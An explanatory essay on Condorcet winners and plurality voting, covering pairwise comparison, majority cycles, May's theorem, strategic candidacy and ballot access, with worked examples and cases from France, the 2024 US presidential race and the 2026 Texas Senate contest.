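# Condorcet Winners under Plurality Voting: How the Electoral System Can Produce the Pairwise Winner

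## What a Condorcet winner is, and what it depends on

A Condorcet winner, or pairwise winner, is the candidate in a given set whom more voters prefer in a one-on-one comparison with each of the others. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It is used mainly to test whether the person who won an election would also have beaten each of the other candidates one-on-one.

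The test matters because a candidate can win under plurality rule even when most voters would have preferred one of the rivals. Under this rule, which governs British parliamentary elections and most elections in the United States, each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins, with or without a majority. A candidate with 40 votes out of 100 beats rivals with 35 and 25, but the other 60 voters could all prefer the same rival to the winner, and nobody could tell this from the count.

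The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and philosopher, described the problem in a 1785 essay on probability and voting. He wrote that ordinary elections were defective because each voter names only a favourite. A person who votes for A "does not announce his view on the preference between B & C", in the translation in Barnett's *The French Connection*. In Condorcet's example, 23 of 60 voters favour A and prefer C to B, 19 favour B and prefer C to A, and 18 favour C, of whom 16 put B second and 2 put A second. Plurality rule elects A with 23 votes, but voters prefer C to A by 37 to 23 and C to B by 41 to 19. They also prefer B to A by 35 to 25, so the pairwise order is the reverse of the plurality order.

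Condorcet concluded that voters should rank all the candidates so that the counters could compare them two at a time. He wanted these comparisons because he saw a vote as a judgement about who would best serve the common good, and he used probability to work out which collective judgement was most likely to be correct. Modern writers mostly leave this out and treat the rankings as preferences.

Following Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015), let n(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. Then x beats y if n(x, y) is greater than n(y, x). The Condorcet winner is the candidate who beats every other candidate, and the Condorcet loser is the candidate who loses to every other. There can be at most one of each, since two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other. In Condorcet's illustration, C is the Condorcet winner and A, whom plurality rule elects, is the Condorcet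 loser. Jean-Charles de Borda, his contemporary and rival, had already noticed that plurality rule can elect the Condorcet loser, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats this as the most pervasive problem with the rule.

A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first is always the Condorcet winner, because that majority prefers her to every rival. But a Condorcet winner may beat each rival with a different majority, and may even be nobody's first choice. Miller (2004) gives an example with four candidates in which 35 voters rank them B, A, C, D, another 33 rank them C, A, D, B, and the remaining 32 rank them D, A, B, C. Every voter ranks A second, yet A beats B by 65 to 35, C by 67 to 33 and D by 68 to 32.

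### An election with 100 voters

Three candidates, Left, Centre and Right, stand for one seat. The 100 voters hold these rankings:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 35 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 13 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 12 | Centre | Right | Left |

To compare Centre with Left, count everyone who ranks Centre higher: the 35 supporters of Right, plus the 13 and the 12 who like Centre best. That makes 60. The same procedure for the other pairs gives:

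| Comparison | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Centre against Left | 60 to 40 | Centre |
| Centre against Right | 65 to 35 | Centre |
| Left against Right | 53 to 47 | Left |

Centre is the Condorcet winner and Right is the Condorcet loser. If everyone votes sincerely, meaning for their favourite, Left gets 40 votes, Right 35 and Centre 25. Left wins the seat under plurality rule, and the Condorcet winner comes last.

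The failure here is milder than in Condorcet's illustration, because Left beats Right and loses only to Centre. Most of the 60 people who prefer Centre to Left support Right and regard Centre as the lesser evil. Most of the 65 who prefer Centre to Right support Left and regard Centre the same way. Centre's pairwise strength therefore consists largely of second preferences, which a plurality ballot does not record.

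### Majority cycles and the left-right line

Some electorates have no Condorcet winner. The smallest example has three voters. One ranks the candidates A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever candidate wins, two voters would prefer the same other candidate. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle. It can arise even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because each majority is a different pair of voters.

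Condorcet found this too, using the same first preferences as before: 23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. This time all 23 of A's supporters prefer B to C, 17 of B's 19 prefer C to A, and 10 of C's 18 prefer A to B. A therefore beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. The plurality totals are identical for both electorates, although C is the Condorcet winner in the first and the second has none. Condorcet did not think cycles were fatal to his method. Barnett recounts that Condorcet proposed setting aside the majority with the smallest support, which here leaves B as the winner, though scholars have found his instructions for elections with more candidates vague.

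Large elections seldom produce cycles, perhaps partly because voters tend to see candidates along a common line. Duncan Black, an economist who rediscovered much of this theory in the 1940s, showed why that would matter. When candidates are arranged from left to right, a voter's preferences are single-peaked if, moving away from her favourite in either direction, she likes each candidate less than the one before. With three candidates, Left, Centre and Right, this excludes only the two of the six possible rankings that put Centre last. A voter whose favourite is Centre may rank the other two either way. The 100 voters above hold exactly the four remaining rankings.

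Black proved that if every voter's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, the favourite of the median voter cannot lose a pairwise comparison. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the position of their favourites. Her favourite, m, beats any candidate y to its right because everyone whose favourite is m, or lies to the left of m, prefers m to y, which is further from their favourite in the same direction. Those voters include the median voter and everyone on her left, who together make up more than half the electorate. The same argument works for any candidate to the left of m.

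In the 100-voter election, 40 voters favour Left, 25 favour Centre and 35 favour Right, so voters 41 to 65 in the line all favour Centre, and the middle of the line falls among them. When the number of voters is even, the two middle voters may have different favourites. Those two candidates may then tie, and a chair has to decide, as Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black*. Only the order matters, not how steeply a voter's liking falls away from her favourite or how far apart the candidates stand.

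The result is about which candidate would win the pairwise comparisons. Plurality rule may not elect that candidate, and in the example it does not when people vote sincerely. The Condorcet winner also need not be a moderate. If 51 of the 100 voters had Left as their favourite, the median voter would be one of them and Left would be the Condorcet winner.

The condition is plausible for a question with a numerical answer, such as the legal school-leaving age. Candidates, though, differ in competence, honesty and party as well as ideology, and once voters weigh two or more such dimensions, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed. Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist who favour pairwise voting, offer some reassurance from the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives, where voters ranked the candidates. Nick Begich, the less extreme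 of two Republicans, stood between Sarah Palin on his right and the Democrat Mary Peltola on his left. Few ballots violated the condition. Palin supporters who ranked Peltola above Begich cast 2% of all ballots, and Peltola supporters who ranked Palin above Begich cast 2.5%. But many Alaskans ranked only one candidate, so their full preferences are unknown.

### Three inputs to a pairwise result

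The discussion so far has taken the candidates and the voters' rankings as given. In an actual election, the pairwise result depends on who the candidates are, how the ballots relate to voters' preferences, and where those preferences come from. Plurality rule can affect who stands, how people vote and possibly what they come to want. How much it does so is an empirical question.

The candidate set is settled first. Black took it as given in his 1948 paper, writing "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" and making the same assumption about candidates, who have simply offered themselves for election. That is reasonable for a theorem but leaves out a good deal when judging an election. If Centre never stands, Left beats Right by 53 to 47 and becomes the Condorcet winner, even though none of the 100 voters has changed her preferences.

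A Condorcet winner who stays in the race remains the Condorcet winner however many rivals drop out, since she only has fewer comparisons to win, but a new candidate might beat her. Being the Condorcet winner among two candidates is therefore a much weaker distinction than being the Condorcet winner among six. Removing the Condorcet winner can also leave an electorate without one. In the four-candidate example where everyone ranks A second, if A is taken off the ballot, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. Foley and Maskin, who rely on rankings from real elections, themselves warn that the voting system can influence who chooses to run.

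The Condorcet winner also depends on the ballots. Miller distinguishes the preference profile, the rankings voters hold, from the ballot profile, the votes they cast. Much of the theory treats the two as identical. Condorcet began by supposing that everyone votes in good faith, and Black thought it reasonable to assume that committee members vote according to how they value the motions. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* includes this condition in its definition of a "Condorcet choice", the alternative that a majority prefers to each other one when members do not deviate from their true preferences.

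Some voters strategically choose a less-liked candidate with a better chance of winning. Suppose all 25 Centre supporters vote for their second choice. Left then gets 53 votes, Right 47 and Centre none. Anyone who inferred preferences from these ballots would conclude that a majority liked Left best and that Left was therefore the Condorcet winner. But in the preference profile, Centre still beats Left by 60 to 40. Even if everyone in this example voted sincerely, the ballots would not identify the Condorcet winner, because a vote for Left does not show whether the voter ranks Centre second or last.

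A Condorcet winner also depends on the voters' preferences, which social choice theory generally takes as given. Condorcet made this simplification explicit, supposing at first that "none of the Voters has any influence on the voices of the others". He knew that assemblies did not behave this way, and he gave a later part of his essay to voters who influence one another, differ in insight or act in bad faith, because nobody could apply the theory in practice without it.

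Suppose everyone in the example votes sincerely and all three candidates stand. During the campaign, 11 of the 13 voters who ranked Centre first and Left second come to prefer Left. Left now beats Centre by 51 to 49 and still beats Right by 53 to 47, so Left is the Condorcet winner, this time in the voters' real preferences. The result is the same whether those 11 changed their minds over a housing policy or because Left was ahead in the polls. It is also unclear how far voters' present rankings would hold under a different voting rule. Foley and Maskin leave open whether American voters would still line up from left to right if elections used pairwise comparison.

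## Why winning a two-candidate race makes a candidate the Condorcet winner

Without Centre, the 100-voter election has only one pairwise comparison, which Left wins by 53 to 47. That win makes Left the Condorcet winner and also gives it the seat. In any two-candidate race where people vote for the candidate they prefer, the election is itself the pairwise comparison, so by definition the winner is the Condorcet winner and the loser is the Condorcet loser.

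A tie is the one exception. If 50 voters preferred each candidate, neither would beat the other and there would be no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a looser definition, under which a Condorcet winner beats or at least ties with every rival, so both candidates would qualify. Ties hardly matter in a large electorate. Voters with no preference between the two count for neither side, so the winner needs more supporters than the rival but may have fewer than half of the electorate.

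### May's theorem and the agreement among voting rules

The British call a contest between two candidates a straight fight, and the standard argument for settling one by majority comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options, A and B, that meets four conditions:

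- Every possible set of votes produces exactly one result, which is a win for A, a win for B or a tie.
- Only the votes matter, and not who cast them (anonymity).
- If every voter changed sides, the result would change sides too (neutrality).
- If A is winning or tied and one voter then moves in A's favour, A wins outright (positive responsiveness).

None of the four conditions is redundant. *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009) gives, for each condition, a rule that breaks it but satisfies the other three. Adopting both options when the votes are tied breaks the first condition, and counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the options breaks neutrality. Treating any result short of unanimity as a tie breaks positive responsiveness, because one extra vote usually leaves the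 tie in place.

Any rule that meets the conditions must be majority rule. Suppose 50 voters choose A, 50 choose B, and the rule names A the winner. If every voter switches sides, B must win by neutrality. But each candidate still has 50 votes, and by anonymity only the totals matter, so A must win. The rule cannot do both, so 50 to 50 has to be a tie. If one voter then switches from B to A, making it 51 to 49, A wins by positive responsiveness, and A still wins after any further switches from B to A. The same argument applies to B.

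Plurality rule is majority rule when only two candidates stand, since the one with more votes has more than half of the votes cast. Why Do Math's *Generalizing Majority Rule* shows that other familiar rules each reduce to majority rule in this case too. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences, so with two candidates the count ends after one round. Under a points system, such as Borda's method, each voter gives w₁ points to her favourite and a smaller number, w₂, to the other candidate. If m voters prefer A and n prefer B, A leads by (m − n)(w₁ − w₂) points, which is positive exactly when m is larger than n. Under approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like, voters who approve of both or neither don't change the gap, and everyone else in effect casts an ordinary vote.

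Under some less familiar rules, the winner of a two-candidate race may not be the Condorcet winner. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki favour majority judgment, in which voters grade each candidate and the one with the better median grade wins. Suppose three voters grade A as excellent, good and poor, and grade B, in the same order, as very good, fair and excellent. Two of the three prefer A, but B wins because B's median is very good and A's is only good. Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, regard such cases as a defect of majority rule, even between two candidates. These cases do not arise in plurality elections, because voters do not grade the candidates.

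### Why a sincere vote is the best vote

The winner of a two-candidate race is the Condorcet winner provided that people vote as they prefer, and with only two candidates they have no reason to do otherwise. If a voter who prefers Left votes for Right or stays home, she can turn a win for Left into a tie or a defeat, but she can never improve Left's result. Miller (1997), in *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate*, therefore describes majority rule with two candidates as strategyproof, because no voter can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin prove a stronger result. They show that majority rule is the only rule that can satisfy six conditions, including that no organised group can gain by misreporting and that voters and candidates are each treated equally.

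This argument assumes that voters care only about which candidate wins. A person who wants to reduce the winner's margin, or to register disgust with both candidates, may not vote for the candidate she prefers. The argument can also fail when a vote expresses a judgement about a fact, which is how Condorcet saw voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a juror who considers only the situation in which her vote would be decisive may have reason to vote against her own opinion, even though every juror wants the correct verdict. In an ordinary two-candidate election, though, it seems fair to read a vote for Left as a preference for Left over Right.

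The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that when three or more candidates can win, the only rule immune to strategic voting is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter decides. The usual rules, which agree when there are two candidates, can also pick different winners. May thought his result would extend to larger sets of candidates, because a group's choices between pairs could determine its choice from the whole set. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the pairwise choices contain no cycles. Hansen also quotes Arrow's point that many methods meet May's conditions when there are more than two alternatives, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

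Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, narrow the field further with two main conditions. A new voter who ranks a candidate first should not cause that candidate to lose, and a newcomer who enters and loses should not cause the defeat of someone who would otherwise have won and who beats the newcomer one-on-one. With a few technical conditions, these single out the rule that picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, apart from how it breaks ties. That rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Plurality rule fails the second condition in the 100-voter election. Centre beats Left if Right stays out, and also beats Right one-on-one, but when Right enters and loses, Centre comes last. Other conditions lead to other rules, as Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge, so no rule for three candidates commands the same agreement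 as majority rule does for two.

### Smaller and larger candidate sets

May's theorem applies to a fixed pair of candidates. Two separate facts help explain what a victory over one opponent implies about a larger field.

A Condorcet winner remains one when rivals drop out. The number n(x, y) depends only on how voters rank x and y relative to each other. Removing a third candidate leaves the order of the others in each ranking unchanged, so the pairwise results among them stay the same. Centre, who beats both rivals in the 100-voter election, would therefore beat either of them in a two-candidate race by the same margin as in the pairwise comparison. The proof assumes that voters don't reorder the remaining candidates when one drops out.

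A candidate who wins a two-candidate race has beaten their only rival, so they are the Condorcet winner of that race, but they may not be the Condorcet winner of the full set of candidates. For example, Left is the Condorcet winner of the race against Right but loses to Centre by 20 votes. Ties aside, every candidate except a Condorcet loser beats at least one rival and is therefore the Condorcet winner of at least one pair. In this election, the Condorcet loser is Right. If a majority cycle includes all the candidates, there is no Condorcet loser, so each candidate is the Condorcet winner of at least one pair even though the full set has no Condorcet winner.

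In one of Miller's examples, which uses British party names, the winner depends on which candidates stand. Of 100 voters, 46 rank Labour first, then Liberal, then Conservative; 20 rank them Liberal, Conservative, Labour; and 34 rank them Conservative, Liberal, Labour. With all three standing and everyone voting sincerely, Labour wins with 46 votes. Without the Liberal, the Conservative beats Labour by 54 to 46. Without the Conservative, the Liberal beats Labour, also by 54 to 46. The winner of each two-candidate race can correctly be called the Condorcet winner of that race, but only the Liberal is the Condorcet winner among all three.

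French presidential elections provide real cases, because the second round is a race between the top two candidates from the first. In 2002 Jacques Chirac came first of 16 candidates with 19.88%, followed by Jean-Marie Le Pen of the extreme right with 16.86%. Lionel Jospin, the socialist prime minister, was eliminated with 16.18%. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2% of the vote, which made him the Condorcet winner of that pair. Yet most polls had predicted that Jospin would beat Chirac in a run-off, according to Balinski and Laraki. They also consider the centrist François Bayrou to have been the Condorcet winner in 2007, when he was eliminated in the first round and Nicolas Sarkozy won the run-off. Polls about hypothetical contests are weaker evidence than a count of votes, but the 2002 run-off count could not show how Chirac would have done against Jospin.

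### How many pairs include the Condorcet winner

Assume that there are m potential candidates and that the majority ranking of them has no ties or cycles, so that one candidate, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. If two of the m were chosen at random to stand, the Condorcet winner would be in the race, and would win it, with probability 2/m. This is because there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the Condorcet winner belongs to m − 1 of them, one for each rival.

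| Potential candidates | Possible pairs | Pairs with the Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | two thirds |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | one half |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | two fifths |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | one fifth |

The share falls quickly as the field grows. With ten potential candidates, those in the bottom half of the majority ranking win 10 of the 45 pairs among them, one more than the Condorcet winner does. Each of those ten victors would be the Condorcet winner of the race on the ballot. (The 2/m figure needs only an overall Condorcet winner; cycles lower down make no difference to it.)

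The same fraction appears in a theorem about voting rules that involve chance. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) study a rule that draws two candidates at random and lets the majority choose between them. Voters have no reason to misreport their preferences, because their votes cannot influence the draw and only two candidates remain after it. The rule elects a Condorcet winner with probability exactly 2/m and never elects a Condorcet loser. Brandt et al. prove that, with three or more voters, no rule that is immune to strategic voting can guarantee the Condorcet winner a better chance. Cutting the field to two before anyone votes therefore removes the incentive to vote strategically, but it may exclude the candidate whom a majority would prefer to each of the others.

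Real elections don't pick the final pair at random, so the Condorcet winner may reach it more or less often than the 2/m baseline. Miller describes an electorate of 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans with two Democratic candidates and one Republican. If all three run, the Republican wins despite being the Condorcet loser. If the Democrats hold a primary first, they nominate the more popular of their two candidates, who is the Condorcet winner and beats the Republican 60 to 40. In the 100-voter election, however, keeping the two candidates with the most first preferences leaves Left and Right, the only one of the three possible pairs that excludes Centre, the Condorcet winner. The baseline is too low for the first case and too high for the second. Which kind of case is more common depends on how plurality rule and the parties reduce the field.

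### What the title adds to the result

If Left beats Right in a strict two-candidate race, Left is by definition the Condorcet winner, as Right would be if Right won. The result alone establishes this, without a survey or ranked ballots. Plurality rule therefore always elects the Condorcet winner in such races, so its perfect record there is no evidence that it chooses well. A more informative claim would require comparing the winner with someone who was not on the ballot, and vote totals, including the American ones from 2024, do not record such comparisons.

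The winner of a two-candidate race may not be the candidate most of the electorate prefers, partly because some people don't vote. Suppose 53 of 100 eligible voters prefer Left to Right, but 10 of them stay home while all 47 who prefer Right vote. Right wins by 47 to 43. Right is the Condorcet winner if the relevant electorate is only those who voted, but Left is if it includes everyone entitled to vote.

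The other reason is a count in stages, as in the US Electoral College, where almost every state awards its electoral votes as a block. Miller illustrates the effect with 15 voters in five districts of three. One party wins two districts by 3 to 0 and loses the other three by 2 to 1, so it loses the election with nine of the 15 votes. May's theorem does not apply, because a count by district breaks anonymity. If one of the party's supporters in a safe district exchanged ballots with an opponent in a district it narrowly lost, the overall vote would still be nine to six, but the party would carry three districts and win. Miller lists the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 and the British general election of 1951 as real cases. Minor candidates ran in all three, so none was strictly a two-candidate race, but the 15-voter example needs only two parties.

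## How plurality rule limits the choice of candidates

Politicians, parties and donors decide who the serious candidates in a plurality election will be, mostly before the campaign starts. Plurality rule shapes their choices because second place wins nothing. In *Political Parties* (1951), the French political scientist Maurice Duverger wrote that electing one member per district by plurality tends to lead to competition between two parties. Political scientists call this Duverger's law.

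Duverger gave a mechanical and a psychological reason why plurality rule limits the number of parties. The mechanical reason is that a party can get votes across a country but come first in almost no districts, and so win few seats. In the British general election of July 2024, Reform UK took 14.3% of the vote and 5 of the 650 seats, while Labour took 33.7% and 411 seats. A party's seat count depends on where its voters live as well as how many it has. In Canada's 2025 election, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democratic Party each received about 6.3% of the vote. The Bloc, which runs only in Quebec, won 22 seats, and the New Democrats, who run across the country, won 7.

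The psychological reason is that people who foresee the penalty act on it in advance. Donors keep their money for parties that can win. Ambitious politicians join one of the two large parties, and small parties merge, make pacts or stay out. Voters may also desert a weak candidate they like, which the next section covers. Lin, Lu and Chen (2020) note in *How Good Is a Two-Party Election Game?* that some formal explanations of the law rest on how voters behave and others on how candidates do. Candidates act first, since voters can desert only politicians who stand.

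### The decision to stand

Suppose winning the office is worth B to a possible candidate, the campaign will cost her C, and her chance of winning is p. On average, she gains pB − C by standing. If her chance is 3%, she can expect to gain only if the office is worth more than 33 times the cost of the campaign. Donors and party workers make a similar calculation, and when they hold back, her chance falls further.

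A candidate probably also cares who wins if she doesn't. In the 100-voter election, suppose that each candidate ranks the other two as most of her own supporters do. Left wins when all three stand. If Right withdraws, all of Right's supporters move to Centre, who then beats Left, so Right's supporters get their second choice instead of their third.

But Right has 35 first preferences to Centre's 25 and may well expect Centre to withdraw. If Centre does, Left beats Right, and Centre gains nothing by re-entering, because Left would also win the three-way race. There are therefore two stable line-ups, Left against Centre and Left against Right, in which no single candidate can get a result she prefers by entering or leaving. Centre, the Condorcet winner, wins the first but is not on the ballot in the second. Which line-up occurs depends on whom the candidates expect to withdraw.

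Economists call this strategic candidacy. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that under any voting procedure that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship, a candidate who would lose anyway can sometimes change the winner by entering or leaving. Plurality rule is more vulnerable to this than rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. Under those rules it can happen only if there is a tie or a majority cycle, but under plurality rule it can happen even with the left-right electorate of the example.

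In 2019 Nigel Farage's Brexit Party stood down in all 317 seats that the Conservatives had won at the previous election, to avoid splitting the pro-Brexit vote. In 2024 the same party, now called Reform UK, contested nearly every seat in Great Britain, and the Conservatives fell to 121 seats. The Conservatives had also lost votes for many other reasons, so Reform's decision explains at most part of the collapse.

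Martin Osborne and Al Slivinski (1996) and Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (1997) separately developed citizen-candidate models, which begin with citizens' decisions about whether to run. Any citizen may run, at a cost, and the winner carries out the policy she likes best. Candidates cannot win votes by promising a different policy, so the policies on offer depend entirely on who runs.

Under plurality rule, the Condorcet winner may choose not to run. In a simple example, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, each votes for the nearest candidate, and two candidates at 20 and 80 tie. A third citizen at 50, the median voter's position, would beat either of them 65 to 35 one-on-one. But if she enters, the candidate at 20 keeps everyone below 35, the candidate at 80 keeps everyone above 65, and she finishes last with 30%. She has paid for a campaign, and the other two are still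 tied. A citizen at 40 would do even worse by entering. She would also get 30%, but she would take more votes from the candidate at 20 than from the one at 80, whom she likes least and who would win with 40%. When voters are spread evenly, the two candidates can stand up to two thirds of the line apart before a centrist can beat them both in a three-way race.

Osborne and Slivinski also found that the two candidates can't take identical positions. If both stood at 50, a newcomer just to one side would take nearly half the vote and win. These models have other outcomes, including a lone candidate at or near the median who goes unchallenged because nobody thinks running is worth the money. So the models show that the Condorcet winner's absence can be stable even when everyone knows she would beat either candidate one-on-one, but they don't predict that she will be absent.

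### Ballot access and primaries

Legal rules also make it harder to run for office. In the United States, each state decides how many signatures an independent or a new party must collect. An independent candidate for statewide office in 2026 needed 275 signatures in Tennessee and 800 in New Jersey, but 45,000 in New York and 113,151 in Texas, according to *Democratic Hostility to Robert Kennedy, Jr*, an article in Ballot Access News, a newsletter that campaigns for easier ballot access.

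Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the article's main subject, began an independent run for president in October 2023. His support in the polls ranged from 20% down to 8% before August 2024 and was 7% in the middle of that month. Democrats challenged his place on the ballot in eleven states. To join the June debate, he had to show by 20 June that he had confirmed ballot access in states with a majority of the electoral votes, but states don't check signatures that early. On 23 August he suspended his campaign and endorsed Donald Trump. The Supreme Court refused to let him take his name off the ballot in Michigan and Wisconsin. In an incomplete national count, he had about 0.5% of the vote.

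Kennedy's withdrawal is evidence that legal obstacles, a shrinking chance of winning and a preference between the front-runners can together reduce a three-way race to two main candidates before anyone votes. Ballot Access News goes further, concluding that Democratic hostility to Kennedy may have lost Kamala Harris the presidency, because his supporters leaned towards Trump and she would have gained had he stayed in. That conclusion relies on a guess about how his voters would have split. A peak of 20% support is also not enough to make Kennedy a likely Condorcet winner.

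The primary is the main filter for candidates inside the large parties. A party with two nominees on the November ballot would split its vote, so it has good reason to choose one beforehand. Sometimes this allows the Condorcet winner to be elected, as in Miller's example of two Democrats who would otherwise lose to a Republican in a mostly Democratic electorate. But only primary voters make the choice, and they may reject the candidate the whole electorate would prefer. Most states, including Texas, then bar primary losers from running in November as independents.

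### Nikki Haley in 2024

Edward Foley, whose work with Maskin on Alaska's ranked ballots is discussed above, thinks this happened in the 2024 presidential election. In January 2025, he argued in *Should We Be Saying “President Haley”?* that most American voters would have preferred Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina, to Trump and also to Harris. Haley had lost the Republican nomination to Trump, so she was not on the November ballot.

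Most of the evidence is in Foley's law review article *The Real Preference of Voters* (2025). In a CBS News poll in January 2024, Haley did better against President Biden than any other Republican. In a Wisconsin poll the next month, Trump was level with Biden, while Haley led Biden by 15 points. In Gallup's January poll, 42% of Americans viewed Trump favourably and 57% unfavourably, while 33% viewed Haley favourably and 34% unfavourably. About one in five voters in Indiana's Republican primary in May chose Haley, two months after she had left the race.

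All of this dates from before July 2024, when Harris replaced Biden, but extending it to Harris is fairly safe. Trump beat Harris by about 50% to 48%, and Foley supposes that Haley would have kept virtually all of Trump's voters and added people who would vote for her but not for him. Some of Trump's supporters might have stayed home, but if one in twenty had, Haley would have started at 47.5% and needed only slightly more than half a point from other voters to pass Harris.

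The contest between Haley and Trump is harder to judge because it depends on Harris's supporters, who voted for neither. Foley concedes that there is no polling on this question and that "we can't know for sure" whether they would have marked a preference between two Republicans or left that part of the ballot blank. He suspects that many would have chosen Haley as the less objectionable of the two, and that Harris would have urged them to, much as she campaigned with the anti-Trump Republican Liz Cheney.

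To beat Trump head-to-head, Haley would have needed the support of most Harris voters. Ignoring minor candidates, the November shares were roughly 50% for Trump and 48% for Harris. If one Trump voter in ten preferred Haley, Trump would have 45 points and Haley 5, so she would need more than 40 of Harris's 48, or over five in six, even if none of the rest preferred Trump. If one in five preferred her, as in Indiana, Trump would have 40 and Haley 10, so she would need more than 30 of the 48, or over five in eight. The Indiana figure may be too high, since some of those primary voters probably didn't vote for Trump in November.

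Given how Democrats felt about Trump, even the higher bar looks within reach, and Haley was quite likely the Condorcet winner among the three. But Democrats never spent a summer campaigning against her as the nominee, and a third of Gallup's sample had no opinion of her. Parsons and Hutchinson (2025), who oppose pairwise voting in public elections, warn in *Reform for Realists* against comparing the real record of existing systems with the hypothetical record of an untested one, in which voters behave as theorists think they should. The warning fits this case well, because the result depends on a vote that was never held.

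### Cornyn and Paxton in Texas

Foley's *Condorcet Voting and the Cornyn-Paxton Race*, written before the 2026 primaries, called the contest for a US Senate seat in Texas a perfect illustration of his argument. John Cornyn, the sitting senator and a traditional conservative, faced a challenge for the Republican nomination from Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, who was well to Cornyn's right. Foley expected Paxton to win the primary if no third Republican entered and Trump did not step in to help Cornyn. He also expected Paxton to win narrowly in November because Texas leans Republican.

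Foley thought Cornyn would almost certainly be the Condorcet winner in a three-way contest with Paxton and Colin Allred, then the likeliest Democratic nominee. Polls showed Cornyn beating Allred more easily than Paxton would, and in a statewide vote between Cornyn and Paxton, Democrats would join moderate Republicans in preferring Cornyn. Foley added that two popular reforms would not have helped. Under California's system, in which all candidates enter one primary and the top two go on to the general election, Paxton and the Democrat would have advanced. Instant-runoff voting would have eliminated Cornyn, assuming he came third in first preferences.

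A third Republican, Wesley Hunt, did enter, but he came third on 3 March, and Cornyn and Paxton went to a runoff (Birenbaum, Johnstone and Martinez 2026, *Cornyn, Paxton advance to GOP runoff for Senate*). Trump endorsed Paxton, who "handily" beat Cornyn (Washington Examiner 2026, *Winner of Paxton-Cornyn Texas Senate primary runoff*). The Democrats had meanwhile nominated James Talarico, a state representative, who faced Paxton in the general election (Pratz 2026, *Texas general election matchups are finally set*). Talarico won, leading 55.1% to 43% in the count two days after the election (Radcliffe 2026, *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton*), and became the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988.

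Foley was right about the primary but wrong about November. His claim about Cornyn is harder to judge. Just before the March primaries, Emerson College Polling's *Cornyn outperforms Paxton in hypothetical head-to-head Senate matchups* supported the idea that Cornyn was the stronger Republican. But two April polls put the Democrat, Talarico, ahead of both men. He led Cornyn by 3 points and Paxton by 5 in Texas Public Opinion Research's *Talarico Leads Both Cornyn and Paxton in Texas Senate General Election* (2026), a survey of 1,018 likely voters. He led Cornyn by 40% to 33% and Paxton by 42% to 34% in the University of Texas poll analysed in Henson and Blank's *Senate Race Polling Reveals Republican Turnout Challenges* (2026). Henson and Blank describe those two leads as indistinguishable.

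If the April polls were right, Talarico was the Condorcet winner among the three, and Texas elected him despite the primary. The polls may have been wrong, since about a quarter of the University of Texas sample named neither candidate and Cornyn was still in an expensive fight with Paxton. In an April letter on the primaries, the University of Houston described Paxton as the Republicans' most vulnerable contender. By the end of July, *Who do I vote for?* (Serrano, 2026) reported that some Cornyn voters were thinking of backing Talarico or not voting. Cornyn would have needed to do about 12 points better than Paxton to win. In the April polls he did one or two points better, so it is doubtful that he was the Condorcet winner, though a campaign without Paxton might have gone very differently.

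### Madison's third name

The worry that a final pair may leave out the best-liked candidate is old in American politics. Under the Constitution, if nobody wins a majority in the Electoral College, the House of Representatives chooses among the top three candidates, with one vote for each state's delegation. In an August 1823 letter to George Hay, a Virginia lawyer, former president James Madison suggested that the two houses of Congress instead vote together, with one vote for each member, and choose between only the top two. Foley rediscovered the letter's importance.

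Madison then wondered whether three names would be better. It "not unfrequently happens", he wrote, that the third candidate would beat either of the first two one-on-one and so "be the real preference of the Voters", meaning the members of Congress. He put the idea aside because he feared that three candidates backed by three parties would make "a prompt & quiet decision" harder to reach.

Foley wants to revive the idea and extend it to the public. In his plan, the November ballot would carry three names and three questions, such as Trump or Harris, Harris or Haley, and Trump or Haley. A candidate who won both of her pairings would take office. If there were a cycle, the candidate whose one defeat was narrowest would win, a rule that Holliday and Pacuit arrived at by another route. Foley believes that Madison would have accepted three candidates had he known of such a solution. That is a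 lot to infer from an aside in a letter that never mentions Condorcet. Madison did handle a copy of Condorcet's essay in 1788, but he was forwarding it to a friend, and scholars usually estimate that he had it for about nine days. Madison also said he feared a slow and noisy Congress, and a tie-breaking formula would address only part of that concern.

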